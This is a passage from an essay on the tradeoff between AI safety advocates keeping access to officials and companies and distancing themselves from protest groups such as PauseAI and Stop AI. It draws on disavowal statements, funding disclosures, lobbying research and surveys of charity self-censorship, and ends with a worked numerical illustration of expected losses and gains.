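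Strong language does little to distinguish one group from another. The Future of Life Institute and the blogger Zvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, both condemned the attack "in the strongest possible terms". Stop AI had used the same phrase about its own cofounder five months earlier. PauseAI's list of dates and messages is more useful to an official because the official can check it. Tone can also undermine a disavowal. Stop AI ended its November statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the forum where it appeared thought this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that the group's cofounder would hurt them.

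*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), an Associated Press report, covered the disavowals from both the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. The Decoder had described the suspect as a likely PauseAI follower and added the group's denial the same day.

Sriram Krishnan, the only White House official known to have commented, still blamed "doomers" two days after the institute's statement. He may not have seen the statement, but he was complaining about warnings of extinction, and a group that believes those warnings cannot disavow them.

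Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos came closest to answering him. Covarrubias thought it was wrong to blame people who work on AI safety, but acknowledged that some people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. Opponents could quote that acknowledgment against Covarrubias. It might also persuade an official that Kairos takes the problem seriously, though there is no evidence of how any official reacted.

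Some people have gone further and warned the companies directly. Stop AI did so when its cofounder disappeared in 2025, and so did the AI safety advocate who wrote *You can't trust violence*. A company is much more likely to notice a call to its security team than a press statement, and it can act on the call. It is unknown whether the callers gained any credibility with the companies.

### Money

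Anton Leicht argues that shared donors make the link between activists and experts believable, which implies that a donor should not fund both. The Future of Life Institute nonetheless funds PauseAI while commenting on legislation through its own policy staff, and it publishes its grants. On 12 May 2026, a month after the attack, it published a grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US, according to the institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). It may have decided on the grant before the attack, but it still disclosed it afterwards.

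This is a lot of money for activists. PauseAI, the international organization, says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, so the grant to its American namesake was about as much as PauseAI spent in an average year.

Disclosing funding makes it easier for opponents to find, but harder for journalists to present as a secret. The institute's statement on the attack did not mention PauseAI, and five days later Goldman's article named the institute as PauseAI's largest single funder. Acknowledging the grants in the statement would have done little harm, since anyone interested could find them, and might have made the institute look more candid.

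The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, reportedly took the opposite approach. A commenter in the disendorsement discussion wrote that it had blocked grants to all advocacy and to anything resembling "calls for violence", a category broad enough to include a joke by a fictional character. The commenter is a critic, and the fund may describe its policy differently. No major AI safety funder seems to have published a rule on supporting both activists and policy institutes.

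If institutes and activists had separate donors, opponents would have one less tie to use against the institutes. Separate funding would not have prevented Politico's 2023 story about AI fellows in Congress, because that story was about a donor's links to AI companies and effective altruism. An institute whose donors do not fund activists can truthfully say so if an official asks, but no official is known to have trusted an institute more for that reason.

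### Speaking in a personal capacity

Staff can also separate themselves from their employers. Someone who signs a letter or attends a rally "in a personal capacity" is telling people that her employer did not authorize it and may disagree. The participant who lobbied Congress with PauseAI US did this. So did a commenter in the disendorsement discussion who quoted Elmore with approval, then added that some safety work inside AI companies was valuable.

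The label lets people speak without waiting for their colleagues to agree, though a statement from one employee carries less weight than one from an institute. But it does not stop politicians from finding out what positions those people have taken. Leicht pointed out in 2025 that a single search would show which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a disputed California AI safety bill, and that aides now brief politicians on the advocates they meet (Leicht).

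The label therefore helps only if the official wants to keep meeting an institute, because he can then tell a journalist that the institute took no part in the rally. It will not deter an official who is looking for a reason to stop. Dan Kaszeta, for example, lost his place at the London conference over tweets that no employer had asked him to write.

### Encode's coalition

An organization can also become known for a particular group of people or a more familiar concern. Encode, the group that OpenAI subpoenaed, began as a network of unpaid students. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, has said it struggled to turn volunteers' energy into results, so it started bringing together people who already had something at stake. They include conservatives worried about families, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, and performers who fear that companies will clone their voices. The coalition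 also includes AI safety researchers.

Revanur describes this as a way to gain political power. It probably also helps Encode avoid association with pause activists. An official who thinks of AI safety as a cause for "doomers" will find it hard to apply that label to a bereaved mother or a Nashville singer. But Encode has to keep partners who want different things, and Revanur says it has clear limits on what it will give up to hold the coalition together.

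Leicht doubts that a new label is enough. He imagines an expert who spent years as head of AI safety returning to Congress as head of "AI security" with the same proposals. Leicht argues that officials would soon recognize the expert and ask what had changed. This objection applies less to Encode's approach because new people are speaking, and many of them cared about their issue before they met anyone from Encode.

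California's legislature offers some evidence on gatekeepers. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, which Encode had cosponsored, Encode kept working with the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and helped negotiate SB 53, the narrower law that followed. In his 2025 article, Leicht had warned safety advocates against another fight like the one over SB 1047, because they would be blamed for whatever proved unpopular. In this case, Encode's work on SB 1047 helped it when SB 53 was negotiated. But Wiener was an ally who had wanted both bills, and Republicans in Washington may have blamed safety advocates as Leicht feared.

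Familiar causes did not protect Encode from OpenAI's subpoena, however.

### Deliberate moderation

Some people avoid the problem by asking for less. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has argued that moderates have an advantage in understanding the issues. Because they look for safety measures that AI companies might adopt, they have to pay attention to details that radicals can ignore, such as how internal politics differ between companies. They also have to convince well-informed people at those companies, who will notice their mistakes.

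Shlegeris's argument about learning is also a reason to value access. If he is right, someone who loses touch with company staff may understand the companies less well and give officials worse advice as a result.

A PauseAI volunteer who used to work in machine learning replied that activists were not as careless as Shlegeris suggested. One of their campaigns was about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and the organizers had considered how its staff would feel. But the volunteer admitted that he struggled to have two-way conversations with people at the leading AI companies. This is one of the few first-hand reports from an activist of lost access, though he did not say whether anyone had refused to talk to him because of PauseAI.

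Another reply suggested a compromise in which someone could donate to PauseAI, or carry one of its milder signs at a protest, and keep some of the advantages Shlegeris described as long as she still cared whether informed people at the companies thought her reasonable. Caring about their opinion may preserve the benefits to her thinking, but they would still decide whether to keep talking to her.

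Moderates risk seeing things too much from the companies' point of view. They can also lose credibility with people who distrust the industry, such as the critics of the AI fellows in Politico's story.

### Asking for a pause and lobbying anyway

Other organizations state their alarming views openly and still ask for meetings. Some British members of Parliament publicly signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also does policy work while calling for a halt to AI development. Da Rui and Fournes see both organizations as natural partners for PauseAI, because they can brief politicians while PauseAI shows that voters care.

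Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI's German chapter has itself briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, about 6% of the chamber. Eight of the 720 members of the European Parliament, including the host, Ondřej Kolář, attended a PauseAI conference held there in February 2026, and the panellists came from four political families. In the same month, PauseAI helped organize a march of about 300 people past AI companies' offices in London. So some politicians will deal with a group that also protests, at least when the protests are lawful.

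These figures are weaker evidence of how many politicians keep away. PauseAI does not report how many refused, and there is no public count of ControlAI's meetings before and after it adopted its current message. To measure how much such openness reduces access, researchers could send politicians the same briefing request and randomly vary whether the sender supports a pause.

The activists also depend on quieter organizations. A volunteer commenting on da Rui and Fournes's article wrote that PauseAI's meetings with politicians could not work without technical research to point to. The volunteer added that one letter from a supporter in Tasmania had been enough to get the offer of a meeting. An unknown voter can apparently get a meeting, but then needs experts' work to be convincing. A research institute that refuses all contact with activists therefore cannot entirely avoid being associated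 with them, because anyone can hand its papers to a politician.

### What distance costs

Activists whom funders avoid may run out of money. *One year of PauseAI UK* put the British group's costs at about £100,000 a year, with no confirmed funding after June 2026. That same month, the international organization expected its money to last only until October and said it needed $300,000 a year to survive. Even people who think protest harms the cause may have reason to worry about this, because PauseAI relies on paid staff and trained organizers to enforce its rules, and a group that loses its staff may keep its angriest supporters.

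Lack of money can also make activists avoid one another. The commenter who described the Survival and Flourishing Fund's policy thought the policy had helped make PauseAI anxious about upsetting donors, and that this anxiety led to its break with PauseAI US. Others in the discussion believed PauseAI had good reasons for the break. If the commenter is right, a funder's caution helped split a movement that outsiders already found confusing, and gave journalists a dispute to report.

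Keeping a distance also makes it harder to influence what activists do. *You can't trust violence* argues that nobody can fully control a movement, so people who worry about its direction should try to steer it instead of avoiding it. Some of that influence may already be lost. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore describes spending a lot of time answering effective altruists' questions in a contest for donations. PauseAI US ranked well but won none of the prize money, though a few readers donated separately. She concluded that trying to convince effective altruists was no longer worth her time.

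## What lost access is worth

Keeping a distance from activists makes sense only if the access it protects is worth more than the pressure the activists could bring. This is premise 4, and it can be false even if the other premises are true. For example, if the adviser at the environmental charity loses her monthly meeting, the climate cause loses only the changes she would have achieved through it.

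### Whether private contact works better than public pressure

Whether public pressure is worth the loss of private access depends partly on which of the two changes policy more. De Bruycker and Beyers (2018), in *Lobbying strategies and success*, examined 78 legislative proposals in the European Union, using media coverage and more than 200 interviews with people who had worked on them. They found that the success of outside lobbying depends on what other tactics a group uses and on the kind of issue, and that it is not inherently more or less successful than inside lobbying.

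Outside lobbying led to success when the group's position had popular support in media debates and when the group worked in a coalition with other organizations. Since the first condition is about the position rather than the group, an unpopular group might still help a popular demand. Because of the second condition, moderates who shun the agitators may reduce what the agitation achieves, but joining a coalition with them would make it easier for officials to blame the moderates too.

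Many groups protest in public and lobby in private at the same time. In October 2010, Greenpeace volunteers protesting over a law on nuclear waste handcuffed themselves together and blocked the way of members of the European Parliament. Greenpeace was also meeting EU officials in private about the law. The nuclear industry's association relied almost entirely on private contact.

Business groups tend to have better access to the European Commission's senior civil servants than nongovernmental organizations do, but this does not seem to help them win more often. *David and Goliath in Brussels* (2016), an article from the London School of Economics (LSE), reports that civil society groups often had more influence on EU decisions than business did. Another LSE article reports that company lobbyists, like citizen groups, did better when they appealed to the public interest in the news. Most of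 that benefit went to groups that sought attention, for example with press conferences, media campaigns or protests.

This evidence suggests that access is not the only thing worth having. It is less useful for judging a blockade, because it covers outside lobbying in general. A group with a popular position might also have won without campaigning, so the pattern may overstate the campaign's effect.

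### How often access changes policy

In 2004 the Australia Institute, a think tank, asked nongovernmental organizations that took part in public debate what came of being consulted, and received 290 responses (Maddison, Denniss and Hamilton, *Silencing Dissent*, 2004). Of the organizations that responded, 93% had taken part in a government consultation, and 71% thought their involvement had been constructive. But 53% did not see the concerns they had raised reflected in current policy. Most of those that did described only minor changes, and one said the government had recognized the problem only after the organization took it to court.

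These answers are a rough guide to influence. A government may adopt a group's idea for its own reasons, and a group that stops a bad proposal may have no new policy to cite. Consultation also includes more than access, since its most common form was written submissions.

Using access costs money too. Maddison and colleagues asked organizations about a typical consultation, and 76% had received no help with their costs, while only 5% had recovered them in full. If the adviser's meetings stopped, her charity could spend the staff time it uses to prepare for them on other work, which would offset part of the loss.

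Changing a bill can take many meetings. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for strict AI safety laws, held more than 400 meetings with US congressional staff in two years. Offices accepted its edits to draft bills in three cases, or about one for every 135 meetings. One of those edits expanded the powers of a safety office. The group also introduced staffers to risks they had never considered, but a former employee admits that nobody really knows what the work achieved. The group then ran out of money and closed, so it could not use those relationships in later legislative fights.

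One edit in 135 meetings may be a reasonable return, because a single clause in a national law could be worth more than two years of salaries. At that rate, though, most meetings change nothing visible, and the average value of a meeting depends on a few successes. Losing three routine meetings may do the adviser's cause very little harm, but losing the one at which her contact would have shown her a draft could set it back a great deal.

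### What groups give up to keep access and funding

Groups also stay silent on some issues to keep their access. Surveys find plenty of this self-censorship, but the share of groups reporting it depends heavily on the wording of the question. Most of the surveys ask about government funding rather than access, though the same department may control both.

Maddison and colleagues report that around 70% of organizations with full or partial government funding felt that the funding restricted their ability to comment on policy. That figure includes organizations that said this happened "rarely"; 47% of fully funded organizations and 36% of partly funded ones answered "sometimes", "often" or "always". When asked separately whether their funding agreement restricted public comment, only 21% of the fully funded and 28% of the partly funded said yes.

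The gap between those answers suggests that many groups feel restricted even without a written rule. Several organizations whose agreements allowed criticism said they held back anyway, and many used the phrase "biting the hand that feeds you." One had seen outspoken groups lose their funding. However, the researchers had invited about 750 organizations, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

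A larger survey followed in 2017, with 1,462 responses. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Australian Charities Forced on ‘Insidious’ Path of Silence* (2017) gives its main results, including answers to two questions that closely resemble earlier ones.

| Belief | 2004 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting organizations risk losing government funding | 90% | 69% |
| Organizations face pressure to bring their public statements into line with policy | 74% | 53% |

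The two surveys reached different samples, so the declines may partly reflect who answered. Sarah Maddison, who worked on both, thought in 2017 that the sector had moved from facing open hostility to "self-silencing", in which organizations acted on the threat without anyone having to repeat it. She did not conclude that the problem was going away. Pressure could also come from inside, since 12% of organizations said their own board or management kept them quiet.

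British charities describe something similar. Charity Times' *Seven in ten charities say politicians ‘have become more hostile to campaigning’* reports a survey from the last years of Conservative government in which 43% said they censored themselves for fear of a political backlash and 34% for fear of losing funding. One charity had "publicly backtracked" on its statements to protect working relationships and money.

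In late 2025, under Labour, the same organization instead surveyed campaigners on whether they felt free to speak out, and 20.5% worried about bad reactions from funders. The questions differ too much to show whether self-censorship had fallen. One campaigner told the Sheila McKechnie Foundation that people were so happy to be "on a better footing with government" that some were slower to criticize it. If that is common, better access can make groups quieter, because they have more to lose.

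In Sweden, by contrast, only 2.2% of about 2,400 organizations agreed in 2012–2013, even somewhat, that they held back criticism of the state and municipalities to avoid risking financial support. Many had little to lose, since nearly half received no municipal money and 71% received none from the state. Some may also have been reluctant to admit holding back in a country where people expect such groups to criticize the government. Organizations that considered municipal money important had three to five times the odds of holding back, but the share of public money in their budgets made no significant difference. Groups that believe they depend on officials may therefore hold back more than their actual finances would justify.

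When charities censor themselves, they lose the good their criticism would have done, even if nobody would have punished them for it. Suppose 100 charities each drop a criticism that would have done 1 unit of good, and each thereby avoids a 10% chance of losing access worth 5 units. Together they give up 100 units to save an expected 50. If the access were worth 20 units, they would save an expected 200, and keeping quiet would be sensible.

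### An illustration with four insiders

The same kind of sum works for an association cost, where one group agitates and others may lose access. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cause has four insiders, each with access worth 10 to the cause, and that a blockade gives each a 10% chance of losing it. The expected loss is 4 × 0.1 × 10 = 4. If the blockade gains the cause 3, the cause is worse off by 1 on average. The group that organized the blockade has no access to lose, so it sees only the gain of 3.

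If each insider's access were worth only 5, the expected loss would be 2, and the blockade would be worthwhile. The insiders might still oppose it, because each expects to lose 0.5, and an organization that thinks mainly about its own standing may give little weight to a gain that goes to everyone. So agitators are likely to underestimate the loss from agitation, and insiders are likely to underestimate the gain.

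With a gain of 3 and a 10% risk, the blockade breaks even when each insider's access is worth 7.5. The table varies what an insider loses and what the blockade gains. In two rows, access is worth 10 over five years, and officials shut the insider out for only one of those years.

| Situation | Value lost by each insider shut out | Expected loss | Gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access lost for good | 10 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
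| Access was producing less | 5 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Shut out for one ordinary year | 2 | 0.8 | 3 | +2.2 |
| Shut out for the year of the main decision | 8 | 3.2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Access lost for good and the blockade achieves nothing | 10 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The gain is usually the hardest number to estimate, and it can be negative. In the large French experiment on climate protests, more extreme tactics reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax. An agitator who counts on a gain of 3 may have an even chance of gaining 8 or losing 2. The average is the same, but half the time the agitation would look like a serious mistake.

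Adding up the four losses also assumes that each insider contributes something the others don't. If all four give the ministry much the same briefing, the cause may need only one of them to keep access. If each has a 10% chance of losing access, all four lose it once in 10,000 times when the risks are independent (0.1⁴), but 10% of the time when a single angry minister decides for all of them. The expected number of insiders shut out is the same in both cases, but a cause with interchangeable insiders is far more likely to lose all its access when one minister decides.

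### Whether access comes back

Groups that have lost access can take some hope from the third Australian survey. *Voices for Change* (Maddison 2023) reports on 401 responses collected between November 2022 and January 2023, after the federal government changed in May 2022. Of those who answered the question, 79% said they had become more successful at influencing federal policy over the previous five years. Some said that ministers had become easier to meet, or that officials now asked for their advice before drafting a policy. Government-funded immigration and refugee organizations were the only sector in which a majority still thought that advocacy might put their funding at risk.

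The new government does not deserve all the credit, because many organizations had hired advocacy staff or formed alliances, and the question covered five years, most of them under the old government. Maddison suggests that the survey drew fewer responses than the 2017 one because the sector was less anxious, but some groups may have closed or given up on advocacy.

So a group may have to wait for an election to regain its access, and it must survive until then. A charity that loses its meetings can keep its experts and return when the minister leaves, but one that loses its grant may have no staff left to send. The adviser's contact is a civil servant who may stay in his job through several governments, so if he has stopped trusting her, a new minister may not help.

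Public campaigning can also create access. One Australian environmental group told Maddison that after years of local advocacy for better representation, voters had elected an independent member of parliament with strong climate policies. The group said the new member met with it regularly and raised its concerns with ministers. Such local campaigning is much milder than a blockade, and climate policy was a major issue for many voters anyway. But a group that avoided public campaigning to protect its meetings with the previous member might never have gained this ally.

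### When caution is worth its price

The case for caution is mainly that insiders can lose access at a critical time because of risks other people take. When officials are drafting a law, a few people with early access may be able to fix a definition or close a loophole that is too technical to explain through a march. If they lose that access during the drafting, regaining it a year later won't restore the chance. The outside activists who put it at risk often have no access of their own and may not know that the talks are taking place. An AI governance organization would have this problem if Congress were writing an AI law and the organization's staff were among the few people outside government reading the drafts. The case is stronger for small organizations, because officials can replace them quietly and they can't count on publicity or a court to restore their access.

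The case against caution is that insiders tend to value access for its own sake. Many have been consulted for years without seeing their concerns in policy. Some already soften what they say to keep their meetings, and the quieter they become, the less their access helps the people they represent. An official who agrees with an adviser may also need public pressure before he can act, in which case her access achieves little until somebody else makes the issue urgent. If the evidence that moderates lose access through association is as thin as it appears, a 10% risk for each insider could be far too high an estimate, and at 2% the expected loss in the illustration is only 0.8.

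Caution therefore looks most reasonable when it is brief and insiders can name a decision that their access might change. It is harder to defend as a permanent rule, because the harm from silence keeps growing while most meetings change nothing. If the adviser's contact is settling the details of a carbon tax this month, she could reasonably ask the other group to postpone its blockade until he has finished, but she would need much better evidence to ask it to give up blockades altogether.
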